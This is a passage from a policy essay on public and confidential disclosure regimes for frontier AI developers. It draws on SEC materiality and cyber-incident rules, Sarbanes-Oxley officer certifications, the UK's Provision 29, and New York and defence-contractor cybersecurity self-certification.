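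Materiality to investors arguably covers more than money. According to the law firm Debevoise (2025), SEC staff reminded companies in 2024 to consider harm to reputation, customer relationships and competitiveness, along with possible lawsuits and investigations. But these are all harms to the company, and a finding that stays secret does not damage the company's reputation.

A safety regime would have to define materiality for readers other than investors. A finding could count as material if a reasonable official or independent expert would probably consider it important in deciding whether people need protection from the model. That test is vaguer than one based on share price, and companies would argue about it, so it would work better alongside automatic triggers like the one for bankruptcy. A developer might have to file whenever one of its models crosses a capability threshold in its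 framework, whenever it skips or fails a test the framework requires, or whenever someone overrules the accountable officer. But a company that must announce every crossed threshold has a reason to set its thresholds high.

Materiality should also only add to the list of required items, never remove any. The SEC is considering the reverse for listed companies. In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy* (2026), the SEC's chair described suggestions for a "materiality overlay", which would let a company omit a required item if the information is not material. That may give investors less to read, but in a safety regime it would let the developer decide privately that a missing test did not matter.

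Strauss and colleagues nevertheless want to start with disclosure to investors. They propose SEC guidance on which AI matters are material, a new Form 8-K item for AI incidents modelled on the cyber rule, a standing section on AI in annual reports, and enforcement against false claims. They deliberately tie the trigger to a meaningful effect on the business, such as a model that misprices loans or an outage that interrupts a service, rather than to a model's capabilities. Their examples of material incidents include significant changes to safety guardrails, but not the discovery of a dangerous capability before release. The pathogen finding would therefore probably never be reported on Form 8-K under their proposal.

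The brief's evidence for a disclosure gap is a set of 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. A small language model classified about two-thirds of those with readable text as positive in tone. Most concerned deals and other commercial news, and few mentioned safety. This fits the claim that companies use the form to advertise, but many 8-K items exist to report commercial events, so a positive tone does not show that anyone withheld a risk. The brief also describes the largest technology companies as not very prominent in the data, but Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet each made between 9 and 14 of these filings, compared with an average of between four and five across all the companies.

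A more basic obstacle is that OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies when the brief appeared, so they had no duty to file with the SEC. The brief attributes this to the 2012 JOBS Act, which raised the number of shareholders a company can have before it must register from 500 to 2,000, or 500 who are not accredited (broadly, wealthy or high-income) investors. Reversing that law would bring more developers into the system, but the pathogen finding would still be immaterial. The SEC has also been moving away from the brief's other proposals. Its chair declined in December 2025 to require specific disclosures about AI risks, and A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) describes his aim as making investor materiality the only standard. A public channel for AI safety would therefore have to be a separate register with its own test of materiality.

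### What companies filed under the cyber rule

The SEC's cyber rule is the closest thing to a trial of such a register because it requires companies to publish embarrassing technical events quickly. In the first hundred days after the rule took effect on 18 December 2023, 11 companies filed. They did so before they had worked out the financial damage, although the SEC had expected most of them to consider it in judging materiality (Debevoise's *100 Days of Cybersecurity Incident Reporting on Form 8-K* (2024)). By 11 February 2025 the number had reached 26, according to *Cyber Disclosure* (2025), a note on TheCorporateCounsel.net. *Cybersecurity Disclosures*, a page by the data vendor edgar.tools, lists 71 incidents at 48 companies up to June 2026. American exchanges list about 4,700 companies, so roughly one in a hundred has filed under the rule in two and a half years.

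Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) found the number surprisingly low, given the growth of ransomware, and judged that companies reported fast but gave only the bare minimum of detail. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) was more favourable, finding that recent filings contained more about the affected systems and stolen data than earlier ones, particularly under Item 1.05. These are lawyers' and journalists' impressions, not measurements, and both could be right if the filings improved from a poor start. Strauss and colleagues conclude that the rule, backed by strong enforcement, seems to have worked, though the evidence for this is much stronger on the speed of disclosure than on its substance.

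Companies soon began using Item 1.05 for incidents they had not judged material, perhaps because filing too much seemed safer than filing late. On 21 May 2024 the head of the SEC's corporate finance division asked them to report such incidents under Item 8.01, a voluntary catch-all, and to keep Item 1.05 for material ones. Companies followed the advice. American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* cites a tracker that counted 29 companies using the mandatory item and 50 using the voluntary one over the next two years. Greenberg Traurig's earlier count, of 15 and 26, gives the same proportion. An AI register would need a similar division from the start, so that a developer could report a worrying but unresolved test result without giving it the same prominence as a confirmed danger.

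The SEC may repeal this rule. In *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), the securities trade association SIFMA and four banking groups ask the SEC to abolish both Item 1.05 and the companion rule, which requires companies to describe each year how they manage cyber risk. They complain that these descriptions have become similar, partly because companies copy one another. They also warn that describing the officers responsible for cyber risk gives attackers a list of people to impersonate. An AI register that named accountable officers would carry some of that risk, though the leaders of frontier developers are already well known. As of November 2026, the SEC had not yet proposed its changes to the risk and governance rules, according to Holland & Knight's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026).

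### Late system cards and unannounced changes

Before California's law took effect, system cards often appeared after the models they described. OpenAI released its research agent, deep research, on 2 February 2025 and the system card on 25 February. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March, calling it experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its card in August. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, saying the model was not at the frontier. Each company could defend its choice because nobody else had set a deadline or decided which releases needed a card.

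The state laws now require the report by the time of deployment, which solves most of this problem. But in the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act, giving a third party access to a model does not count as deployment if the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A developer could try to describe an early release as an evaluation, although that would be hard to argue for a product with millions of users. With a register, the developer would at least have to file before opening access, and anyone could compare the filing time with the launch time.

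Publishing at launch also leaves outsiders little chance to react, because they receive a long technical document on the day the company is promoting the product and customers are already using it. The British ban on mixing inside information with marketing would help slightly. Requiring developers to file a few working days before release would help more, but it would give competitors advance notice, and developers would resist it strongly in an industry that releases models every few weeks.

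Changes to frameworks are harder to notice than a missing system card. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it published a list of changes with the new version. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that the list omitted the removal of a requirement to run safety tests on fine-tuned versions of models. An outsider could find this only by comparing the two versions closely. Developers can also change their practice without revising the framework, as when Anthropic altered its autonomy tests without updating its scaling policy.

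The state laws give developers 30 days to publish a material change to their frameworks, which is a long time in this industry. A developer could weaken its framework on Monday, release a model under the new version on Tuesday, and explain the change four weeks later. New York's law also does not require the company to keep the old version available or mark the differences. A register could solve both problems with little effort. The developer would file each new version with a marked comparison, and the change would take effect only on filing. A court or regulator would then judge each release by the version on the register on the day of release. The register would not reveal changes in practice that the company never wrote down.

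### Dangerous findings and the confidential tier

Some information about AI models would help people who want to cause harm. A full account of the pathogen test might include the prompts that worked, the step the model helped with and ways round its safeguards. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes giving different information to different recipients. Governments, independent experts and developers that contribute their own reports would receive information about test results, incidents and safeguards. Only governments would also receive details of training and development. Because information could still leak, the paper proposes choosing recipients partly by their ability to protect it.

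*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) applies a similar division to models that developers use in-house. It recommends a high-level public report, redacted where necessary, and a detailed private one for regulators and trusted evaluators. Developers would issue both every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changed significantly. According to the paper, a company can usually disclose the general methods it uses to shape a model's behaviour without risk, but details of the particular monitors and filters that catch violations could expose a weakness. Other information is sensitive only for a while, so a developer could, for instance, tell regulators how an internal model relates to a public one and tell the public after a short delay.

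For the pathogen finding, the public entry could give the date the model crossed the company's biological threshold, name the outside evaluators who confirmed it, and state that the company had postponed the release. The prompts and the name of the pathogen would go in a confidential annex. The public would learn that the risk was real and that the company's safeguards now mattered a great deal, without learning how to exploit the model.

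Even a bare announcement may sometimes reveal too much. In the dispute over the cyber rule, Anjelica Dortch of the Independent Community Bankers of America told American Banker that even a filing with no technical detail can show automated attackers which bank to probe. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a think tank, replied that calling such a filing a roadmap "is a stretch", because it doesn't describe the vulnerability. Dalton has the better argument for most cyber incidents. The worry is stronger for an AI model already on sale, because every customer could learn from an announcement that its biological safeguards have failed which product to try. A delay of days or weeks while the developer repairs the safeguards would be reasonable. If the developer has released the model's weights, it cannot recall them, so waiting protects hardly anyone, and publication at least warns those who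 can prepare.

The objection to two tiers is that the confidential one will gradually absorb everything. A developer's lawyers will nearly always prefer it, officials avoid arguments by agreeing to it, and the public cannot contest the secrecy of a document it does not know exists. The banks' campaign gives this objection some support. The same five groups that want to abolish public filings of cyber incidents have lobbied to renew a law that protects the confidential sharing of threat information. They also argue that confidential reports already give bank regulators what they need. Dalton replies that confidential sharing helps defenders, while public filings let the market judge how well a company manages its risks. Public disclosure starts from a weaker position in AI, because the state laws send incident reports and internal-use summaries straight to the confidential tier. New York will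 let the public report incidents to the state but not read developers' reports.

Confidentiality has advantages. Kolt and colleagues point out that a duty to disclose test results may discourage some developers from testing rigorously, and Charnock and colleagues expect developers to be more open in a private review. Full publication might therefore bring less information to light. But fear of bad publicity is one of the few pressures on a developer that has done nothing illegal, and a confidential tier with no limits would remove it.

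The most practical limit on secrecy is to require a public entry for every confidential filing. The entry would give the date, the general subject, the legal ground for secrecy and the day the secrecy expires unless the regulator renews it. Outsiders could then count the withheld documents and ask why one developer had forty and another had three. Someone other than the company should approve the secrecy, as with the American delay for cyber incidents. The regulator would need enough technical staff to decide quickly, but a missed deadline should not trigger publication of the annex, because that could release the details it was meant to protect. The public entry can appear on time even if the regulator's decision is late.

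Neither tier shows whether the developer has told the truth. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that reports are hard to verify without access to the internal models and the systems around them. They still think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record can be used against them if their claims prove false. That is too optimistic where nobody outside the company is likely to discover the truth. Their argument also assumes that the company has made claims definite enough to be false, and a register of carefully worded summaries might not contain any.

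## The signed statement in listed companies

Since August 2002, chief executives and finance chiefs of American listed companies have had to certify, in signed statements, their companies' reports and the procedures behind them. This requires them to make definite claims, which can be proved false in a way that vague ones can't. Congress imposed the duty in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which it passed in July 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Enron's former chief executive had told a congressional committee that he knew of no improper arrangements to hide the company's debts.

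### Three statements in one Act

The Act contains three statements, which differ in who makes them, what they cover and whether anyone outside the company checks them. Section 302, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, applies to every annual and quarterly report. The chief executive and the finance chief must each certify that:

- they have reviewed the report;
- based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and leaves out nothing material that would make it misleading;
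- based on their knowledge, the financial information fairly presents the company's condition and results in all material respects;
- they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have designed them so that material information reaches them, have evaluated how well they work, and have put their conclusions in the report;
- they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant flaws in the controls, and about any fraud by managers or by staff with a significant role in them;
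- the report discloses significant changes in the controls since the evaluation.

Internal controls are the checks a company uses to keep its records accurate, such as a rule that the employee who approves a payment cannot also make it. The fraud clause has no materiality threshold, so the officers must report even a small fraud by a manager.

The SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), the rule that put section 302 into effect, requires officers to use the SEC's exact wording, without even trivial changes, so lawyers cannot soften the claim. The SEC also read "fairly presents" as broader than compliance with accounting rules. An officer whose company followed every accounting rule but still gave investors a misleading picture has signed a false certificate. The SEC can take action against that officer, and investors may be able to sue.

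Section 404 deals only with the controls. Under the SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2003), management must assess each year whether the controls over financial reporting were effective at year end, and name the framework it used to judge them. A framework here is a published set of criteria for good controls, issued by a body that consulted the public before adopting it. The AI laws use the word differently. Management may not call the controls effective if it has found any material weakness, meaning a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material error in the accounts will go unnoticed. The company's auditor then tests the controls and gives its own opinion. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted smaller companies from the auditor's opinion, but their management must still make the assessment.

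Section 906, codified in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, made false certification a crime. The same two officers must certify that each report containing financial statements "fully complies" with the reporting requirements and fairly presents the company's condition. An officer who signs knowing that this is untrue faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, and one who does so "willfully" faces up to twenty years and $5 million. The section does not define the difference between "knowing" and "willful" violations, and prosecutors have used it sparingly.

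Officers can go to prison for signing a false section 906 certificate. Companies at first delivered these certificates in several ways, including private letters to the SEC that investors never saw. In 2003 the SEC required companies to file both kinds of certificate as exhibits on EDGAR, its public database, partly so that it and the Department of Justice could see who had complied.

The officers vouch for the company's reports and the controls behind them. They do not certify that the company obeyed the law in general or managed its risks well. A frontier developer that certified compliance with its own framework would therefore be making a different kind of claim, about its conduct as well as its documents.

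### Why "based on my knowledge" matters

Because of the knowledge wording, officers certify only that they know of nothing materially wrong. Without it, they would be guaranteeing thousands of figures that other people had produced, and an honest chief executive could sign a false certificate because a subsidiary had lied to headquarters. The SEC said the wording was not meant to change officers' existing obligations.

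Section 302 also has a clause on controls, which isn't limited to what the officers know. They state as a fact that they have set up procedures to bring material information to them. The present form allows them to say that others designed the procedures under their supervision, but they still have to vouch for the procedures. Without this clause, an officer would be safest staying uninformed, a weakness that the good-faith exception in the state AI laws has.

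In the case of the biology team that skipped its test, an officer who had signed only the knowledge clauses could truthfully say that nobody had told her. If she had also certified that she had procedures for learning about skipped tests, and had none, her certificate would be false even if she knew nothing about the skipped test. If she had reasonable procedures but a team leader lied to her, she would probably have a good defence. This is close to the reasonable-steps standard for senior managers in British banks, although the American version depends on a statement the officer has already signed.

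The knowledge wording still makes enforcement harder. To show that an officer broke the second or third clause, an investigator has to establish what she knew when she signed, and executives can keep bad news out of their email. The controls clause helps most when the procedures leave records that she cannot easily remove.

### How sub-certification works

A chief executive with 50,000 employees cannot check what each division recorded, so the information has to come from people lower in the company. Many companies use sub-certification, in which the people who run the divisions, the local accounts and the main controls sign statements about their own areas before each filing. The finance department or a special committee collects the statements, investigates any exceptions and briefs the two top officers before they sign. The Act does not require this, and the SEC let companies design their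 own procedures, recommending only that they set up a committee to decide what was material.

British companies are now adopting similar methods. EY's *Provision 29* (2026) reviewed more than 100 annual reports from the FTSE 350, the larger companies on the London market, and found that the companies usually began with signed statements from managers. At the publisher and events company Informa, managers certify every quarter that their controls work. At Breedon, a building-materials company, the person in charge of each process certifies this once a year. Specialist departments then test some of the controls, and internal auditors test a selection.

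A long chain of signatures can provide less assurance than it seems to. If forty managers sign, and each statement independently has a 2% chance of containing a mistake, there is about a 55% chance that at least one is wrong. Managers may also sign because their boss has a filing due the next day. If each manager vouches only for their own area, nobody vouches for tasks that fall between areas, such as passing the final version of a model from the training team to the testing team.

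Sub-certification is most useful when somebody refuses to sign or adds an exception. If a biology team leader writes "we tested an earlier version, not the one on sale", the accountable officer can't later claim she didn't know. She can order a new test, disclose the gap or refuse to sign. If she signs without qualification, the team leader's note becomes evidence against her. This works only if team leaders can add exceptions without damaging their careers, so a company where nobody has ever added one has reason to doubt its procedure.

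### Weaker and broader forms

The New York Stock Exchange requires much less. Each year, the chief executive of every listed company must certify that they know of no breach of the exchange's corporate governance rules, such as the rule that most directors must be independent. The chief executive can qualify the certificate if there has been a breach, and must also notify the exchange promptly when any executive officer learns of one. This is closer to a compliance statement than section 302, because it concerns the company's conduct. But it has no clause about controls, so a chief executive who never asked about breaches could sign it honestly. It therefore suits rules that are easy to check, such as the one on independent directors, better than it suits safety tests.

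The UK Corporate Governance Code relies on "comply or explain". PwC's *Provision 29* explains that the Listing Rules require companies in the main listing category and closed-ended investment funds to apply the Code's principles and either comply with its detailed provisions or explain why they have not. A company may, for example, let one person serve as both chair and chief executive if it gives its reasons. This allows for unusual companies and gives them little reason to pretend that they comply. Its weakness is that the main judges of the explanation are shareholders, who can vote against directors or sell their shares, while people whom an AI model puts at risk can do neither.

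Companies do not always follow even this mild regime. The Financial Reporting Council writes the Code, and its *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting 2024* found 25 companies in its sample that did not report clearly, or at all, whether they had reviewed the effectiveness of their internal controls. Such a review of controls had been part of the Code for years.

The Code now also requires a firmer statement. CPIA's *Provision 29 and non legislative progress towards audit and corporate governance reform* (2026) recounts that the government considered stronger rules on boards' accountability after two official reviews. When the prospects for legislation faded, one of the main proposals was added to the Code instead. Under Provision 29, for financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, boards must declare in the annual report whether the company's material controls were effective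 on the balance-sheet date. They must also describe how they monitored and reviewed the controls, any controls that did not work, and what they have done or plan to do about them.

Provision 29 is broader than section 404 because it covers operational and compliance controls as well as financial ones. A listed AI developer might have to consider whether its procedure for blocking the release of untested models is a material control. In other respects the British declaration is weaker. The board makes it collectively and, under "comply or explain", may decline to make it if it explains why. According to the FRC's *Provision 29 Mythbuster*, companies can choose their own wording and need not list their material controls or obtain outside assurance. The FRC's *Mythbuster* (2026) on auditors adds that the auditor reads the declaration and considers whether it conflicts with the accounts or the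 audit's findings, but does not have to test the controls.

Another weakness is that the statement covers controls on a single date. If a control fails in March and the company repairs it by December, the FRC does not expect the board to report the failure unless it has already become public. This may be acceptable for accounts, because the company can correct the figures before it publishes them. But if a dangerous model went on sale in March, customers would have had access to it for nine months by December. A Federal Reserve form for large banks is stricter because the finance chief attests that the controls over the data were effective throughout the year.

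| Statement | Who makes it | What it claims | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 302 | Chief executive and finance chief | The report is accurate to their knowledge; they have set up and evaluated controls | None on the certificate itself |
| Section 404 | Management | Financial controls were effective at year end | Auditor's opinion, except at smaller companies |
| Section 906 | Chief executive and finance chief | The report fully complies and fairly presents the company's condition | None on the certificate itself |
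| New York Stock Exchange | Chief executive | He or she knows of no breach of the governance rules | None |
| "Comply or explain" | Company | It followed each provision, or has given its reasons | Auditor reviews some statements |
| Provision 29 | Board | Material controls were effective on the balance-sheet date | Auditor reads the declaration but need not test the controls |

No company has yet had to make a Provision 29 declaration. EY expects the first from mid-February 2027, so the early examples come from companies' preparations. The FRC believes that most companies have identified between 30 and 50 material controls. Eurocell, which makes building products, has about 30, and counts a control as material if outside stakeholders would want assurance that it is effective. That definition would suit AI better than one based on profit. The water company United Utilities concentrates on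 risks that could, in a remote but plausible case, cause it to fail. That approach would leave out most harm to other people.

Of the annual reports EY examined, 41% mentioned testing material controls. EY counted no FTSE 350 company that reported using outsiders for the testing, though it also describes Trustpilot as having hired outside help to test whether its controls worked. It also found that companies were replacing pass-or-fail ratings with grades such as "room for improvement". In the declaration, boards will reduce those grades to a single conclusion, and readers may never learn how close the decision was. EY sells advice and assurance on controls, so it has an interest in saying that boards need more evidence, but its counts agree with the FRC's view that companies are still at an early stage.

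### How investors reacted to the first certificates

On 27 June 2002, before Congress acted, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 companies with annual revenue above $1.2 billion to swear that their recent reports were accurate or explain under oath why they could not. The deadline was 14 August for 688 of the companies. Because the companies had already published the figures, researchers had an unusual chance to study the effect of the signature.

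The researchers mostly used event studies, which measure a share's abnormal return on a particular day. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the return predicted from the share's past relationship to the market, which is α plus β times the market's return that day. A positive average abnormal return across many companies suggests that investors learned something good about them.

Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found no such effect when they examined the 688 companies in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* They concluded that certification was a "non-event", both for companies that certified and for those that did not. Haslem's explanation was that investors had already worked out which companies were good and which were bad (Florida State University, 2007). That is plausible, because more than 95% of the companies certified on time, and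 those that did not were already bankrupt or known to have accounting problems.

*CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) reached the opposite conclusion about the same order, finding that the companies that certified had positive abnormal returns on average. Since the two studies disagree about the same event, the effect is probably small enough to depend on the sample and method.

The clearest positive result comes from *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2005), which studied 40 bank holding companies, all of which certified by the deadline. The abnormal return on the day of certification was statistically significant only for those that certified at least five days early. Hirtle suggests that the first few certificates may have settled investors' doubts about the other banks. Allowing for this, she estimated a total gain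 of 0.85% to 1%, or as much as $100 million for a bank worth $10 billion. The gains were larger at banks that outsiders found harder to assess, such as those whose debt the rating agencies graded differently. Analysts' forecasts of the banks' earnings also varied less the following year, though many other things changed that year.

Hirtle's result suggests that a signature may be worth more when outsiders can see little for themselves, as is the case with frontier developers' safety work. But the Federal Reserve already collected these banks' accounts every quarter and spot-checked them during examinations. Investors may have trusted the signatures partly because these checks made a false one risky, and no examiner yet does the same work at AI developers.

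The signature may also have changed executives' behaviour even if the share price stayed flat. Event studies measure what investors learned within a few days, but an executive who expects to sign every quarter may come to ask harder questions over several years.

### Whether companies admitted their weaknesses

Evidence on behaviour is scarcer. *Strengthening Accountability for Aviation Safety*, by Sierra Blazer and Cary Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, cites a 2006 survey in which 68% of auditors thought the certification requirement had improved the integrity of financial reporting, and a similar survey in which company directors thought it had made chief executives more diligent. One director recalled a "passing the buck kind of mentality" before the Act. The article concludes that the requirement has succeeded in preventing fraud, but the surveys can't show this because neither measured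 fraud. The directors and auditors saw executives at work, so their opinions are worth something, but the Act had also given auditors a great deal of new business.

Some companies certified their accounts before the law required it. *Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that these companies were less likely to use accounting choices to inflate their income. They were probably more careful to begin with, so the finding does not show that signing made them honest. It may even mean that outsiders learn less from a compulsory signature than from a voluntary one, because every company has to sign.

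Research on section 404 is more discouraging. The accounting researchers Sarah Rice and David Weber examined nearly 500 companies that later had to correct errors in their published accounts linked to weak controls. Only about a third had reported the weaknesses at the time, and the proportion fell over the years. Companies that needed to raise outside money were less likely to have reported them. The other two-thirds were not necessarily lying, since some managers may not have known about a weakness that became obvious later. But all these companies had assessed their controls and published conclusions, and in most cases the process failed to identify or disclose a serious weakness.

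Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu then found no evidence that companies which had hidden a weakness faced heavier penalties after correcting their accounts than companies which had reported one. Shareholder lawsuits and changes of management and auditor were more common at the companies that had reported their weaknesses beforehand. One likely reason is that an earlier admission helps to prove that managers knew about the problem. For an AI law, this is probably the most important finding from the accounting research. If a developer that admits to skipping a test is more likely to be sued than one that says nothing, its lawyers will advise it to stay silent. A regulator would need to penalise concealment more heavily than the lapse, and give developers credit for admitting lapses early.

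Having to meet a strict standard can also protect a company's chief executive. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore, in *Certification Effect of New Legislation*, compared companies just above and just below the size at which a temporary exemption from part of the Act applied. After correcting their accounts, companies that had to meet the full requirements were less likely to replace their chief executive than exempt companies were. They found no such difference for finance chiefs, who are more directly responsible for the accounts. They argue that having to meet stricter rules makes a company look respectable, which reduces the pressure on it to act when something goes wrong. A signed safety statement might do the same for an AI developer.

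### What the signature does by itself

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act introduced the signed statement alongside several other measures. It set up a new regulator for auditors, made it unlawful for executives to mislead auditors, and made chief executives and finance chiefs repay some bonuses if misconduct led to a correction of the accounts. Section 404 required detailed testing of internal controls, and section 906 added the threat of prison. An improvement in American accounts after 2002 could have come from any of these measures, or from boards' alarm at the Enron and WorldCom scandals.

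The SEC's order of June 2002 comes closest to a test of the signature alone, but section 906 became law on 30 July, two weeks before the main deadline, so some executives signed knowing that Congress had just created long prison terms for false certificates. The comparison by Pozner and colleagues isolates the effect of the stricter requirements, because executives on both sides of the threshold had to sign under section 302. No study gives a reliable estimate of the signature's own effect. The evidence suggests that investors learned little from the signatures, and that signing probably made some executives more careful but did not stop companies from hiding weaknesses.

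The signed statement itself costs companies little. The SEC estimated that certification would add five hours to the work on a foreign company's annual report, mainly for "reading and thinking critically" about it. Section 404 cost far more. The SEC expected management's assessment to cost about $91,000 per company a year, excluding the auditor's work. In 2005, a survey of 217 mostly large companies by Financial Executives International, whose members had to do the work, put the average first-year cost at about $4.4 million, including the auditor's fees. Costs fell as companies and auditors gained experience. In 2025, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that when a company lost its exemption from the auditor's opinion, its audit fees typically rose by about 13%, or $219,000.

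These figures make cost a weak objection to requiring a signature from large frontier developers. Even $4.4 million would be less than 1% of the smallest such developer's revenue. The harder problem is that most spending under section 404 goes to checking whether the statement is true, and a law that copied only the signature would be cheap largely because it omitted those checks.

### Where the analogy with accounts breaks down

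An accountant who signs a statement can rely on detailed rules that other accountants share and on countable transactions. An auditor can ask a bank to confirm a balance, visit a warehouse or trace an invoice. When accounts turn out to be wrong, the company corrects them in public, and anyone can look up who certified the false version. Rice and Weber's research depended on those corrections.

AI risk assessment has no equivalent of accounting rules or financial transactions. Two competent teams can test the same model for dangerous biological knowledge, use different prompts and reach different conclusions, without either breaking an accepted standard. Experience can't quickly show whether an estimate is right either. If a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 a year and the true figure is 1 in 1,000, there is still a 99% chance of ten years without one, after which the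 developer's estimate would seem right despite being ten times too low.

Financial accounts are less certain than this comparison implies. A bank has to estimate how many of its borrowers will default, and Hirtle points out that such estimates make its reported income hard for outsiders to judge. A company can also be fragile even when its accounts are accurate. GAO noted in a review of bank audits that three of the thirty largest American banks failed in spring 2023, shortly after their auditors had finished work on their financial statements. Executives have signed statements about uncertain matters for decades, but even in banking, signing has never meant certifying that the company was safe.

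Defenders of a signed statement for AI can reply that executives also certify a process under section 302. The SEC deliberately extended the clause on controls to non-financial information, including developments and risks that a company may have to disclose. Executives therefore already certify that they have a reliable process for learning of problems such as a product defect. Blazer and Coglianese use a similar argument in proposing that the chief executives of aircraft makers sign for safety. A chief executive cannot check hundreds of technical tests or every bookkeeping entry, but is responsible in both cases for choosing capable people and overseeing the controls.

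This reply is right about much of what a frontier developer would have to certify. Whether a team ran a test, which version of the model it tested, when it did so, and whether the result reached the accountable officer before the release are all matters of fact. An investigator with access to the company's records could check them much as an auditor checks an invoice, without any agreed way of measuring catastrophic risk. A developer's statement could separate facts from forecasts as the Federal Reserve's form for bank stress tests does. These tests estimate how a bank would fare in a severe recession, and the bank's finance chief attests that the actual data are correct but does not attest to the projections.

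The reply is weaker on whether the process is good enough. Under section 404, management and the auditor both judge the company's controls against criteria that somebody else wrote after public consultation. A frontier developer would judge its process against a framework it had written itself, in a field where experts still disagree about how to draw out a model's hidden abilities. It could truthfully certify that it had run every test in its framework and still release a dangerous model because those were the wrong tests.

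## Self-certifying technical safeguards, and a model statement for AI

Financial firms in New York, American defence contractors and Facebook have had to sign periodic statements about technical safeguards, such as encryption, access controls and privacy reviews. These safeguards resemble a frontier developer's tests and controls more closely than financial accounts do, since a missing safeguard may cause no visible harm for years. The financial firms and the contractors certify against rules the government wrote, so they cannot pass by lowering their own standards.

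### New York's cybersecurity certificate

New York's Department of Financial Services (NYDFS), which now also houses the AI office DIGIT, has collected yearly cybersecurity certificates from banks, insurers and other financial firms since 2018. On the original form, NYDFS's *Certification of Compliance*, the board or a senior officer certified only that they had reviewed documents "as necessary" and that, to the best of their knowledge, the firm's programme complied. A firm that had found serious gaps had to record them and its repair plans internally. The department could inspect these records, but the firm did not have to volunteer them.

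The amended rule, NYDFS's *2023 DFS Cybersecurity Regulation* (2023), requires each firm, by 15 April, either to certify that it "materially complied" during the previous calendar year or to acknowledge that it did not. An acknowledgement must identify every section the firm failed to comply with, describe the nature and extent of the failure, and either give a timetable for repairs or confirm that they are complete. The firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must both sign either statement.

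The new certificate also covers the preceding year. The old rule had firms certify that they were "in compliance", which a firm could arguably say after repairing a fault the week before it filed. The new rule counts a material failure to comply with any section for 24 hours as a violation, so a firm whose safeguards failed for a weekend in March has to consider that failure before it certifies. Most British boards would not have to do so under Provision 29.

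The new rule also drops the knowledge wording. A certificate must rest on data and documentation "sufficient to accurately determine and demonstrate" material compliance, and the firm must keep that evidence for five years. An executive who signs without asking for this evidence has broken the rule even if the firm complied. This is simpler to enforce than section 302's clause on controls, because an examiner can ask to see the evidence.

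Many of the requirements are easy to check. Everyone who logs into a firm's systems must use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone), unless the security chief has approved an equally secure alternative in writing and reviews it at least once a year. Firms must also test every year that they can restore their systems from backups. Other duties, such as "risk-based" monitoring of users, are more open to interpretation. Allowing alternatives with written approval would suit AI developers well, because they often have good reasons to replace an outdated test, and the approval would record who made the decision and when.

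The accuracy of the certificates is hard to judge. The department has fined several firms over certificates it found to be false, but regulators tend to find such cases after a breach or an examination, so the cases do not show how often certificates are false. A better measure would compare the certificates with examiners' findings at a random sample of the firms that signed them.

### How defence contractors score themselves

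The US defence department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) attaches a number to the signed statement. It applies to contractors that handle non-public government information on their own systems. eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) sets out three levels. Level 1 has 15 basic requirements, which contractors assess themselves every year. Level 2, for more sensitive information, has 110 requirements, which either the company or an outside assessor checks every three years, depending on the contract. Level 3 adds 24 more, which government assessors check.

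At Level 2 a company starts with 110 points and loses five, three or one for each requirement it has not met, depending on how much damage the gap could do. Forty-two requirements are worth five points, 14 are worth three and 51 are worth one. For two others, the company loses up to five points, depending on how much of the safeguard is in place. The remaining requirement is a written security plan, and a company cannot complete the assessment without one. A company that had a plan and nothing else would lose 313 points and score −203.

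A company with small gaps can obtain a conditional pass, which expires if it does not fix them within 180 days. It must score at least 88 out of 110 (80%), and every unmet requirement must be worth only one point, with a narrow exception for encryption. A few requirements must be met even for a conditional pass. The limits on which requirements can be unmet apparently exist because a high total can hide a serious gap. A contractor with 20 eligible one-point gaps scores 90 and can pass conditionally, whereas one that lacks only one five-point safeguard scores 105 and cannot.

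The company may mark a requirement as met only if it has final evidence, not drafts or working papers, for every part of it. But it may also mark a requirement as met despite a temporary deficiency that it is properly correcting or a lasting exception described in its security plan, so two careful assessors could reach different scores.

An "affirming official" then signs. This must be a senior person who is responsible for the company's compliance and has the authority to affirm it, so the person in charge of compliance is also the one who signs. The official states that the company "has implemented and will maintain implementation of" all the applicable requirements, and repeats the statement every year. The statement is not qualified by "to the best of my knowledge". It also includes a promise about the future, which nobody can verify on the day of signing. Federal Register (2025), the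 rule that brought CMMC into defence contracts, partly addresses this by treating an affirmation as "current" only if compliance has not changed since it was signed, so a statement can go out of date before the next one is due.

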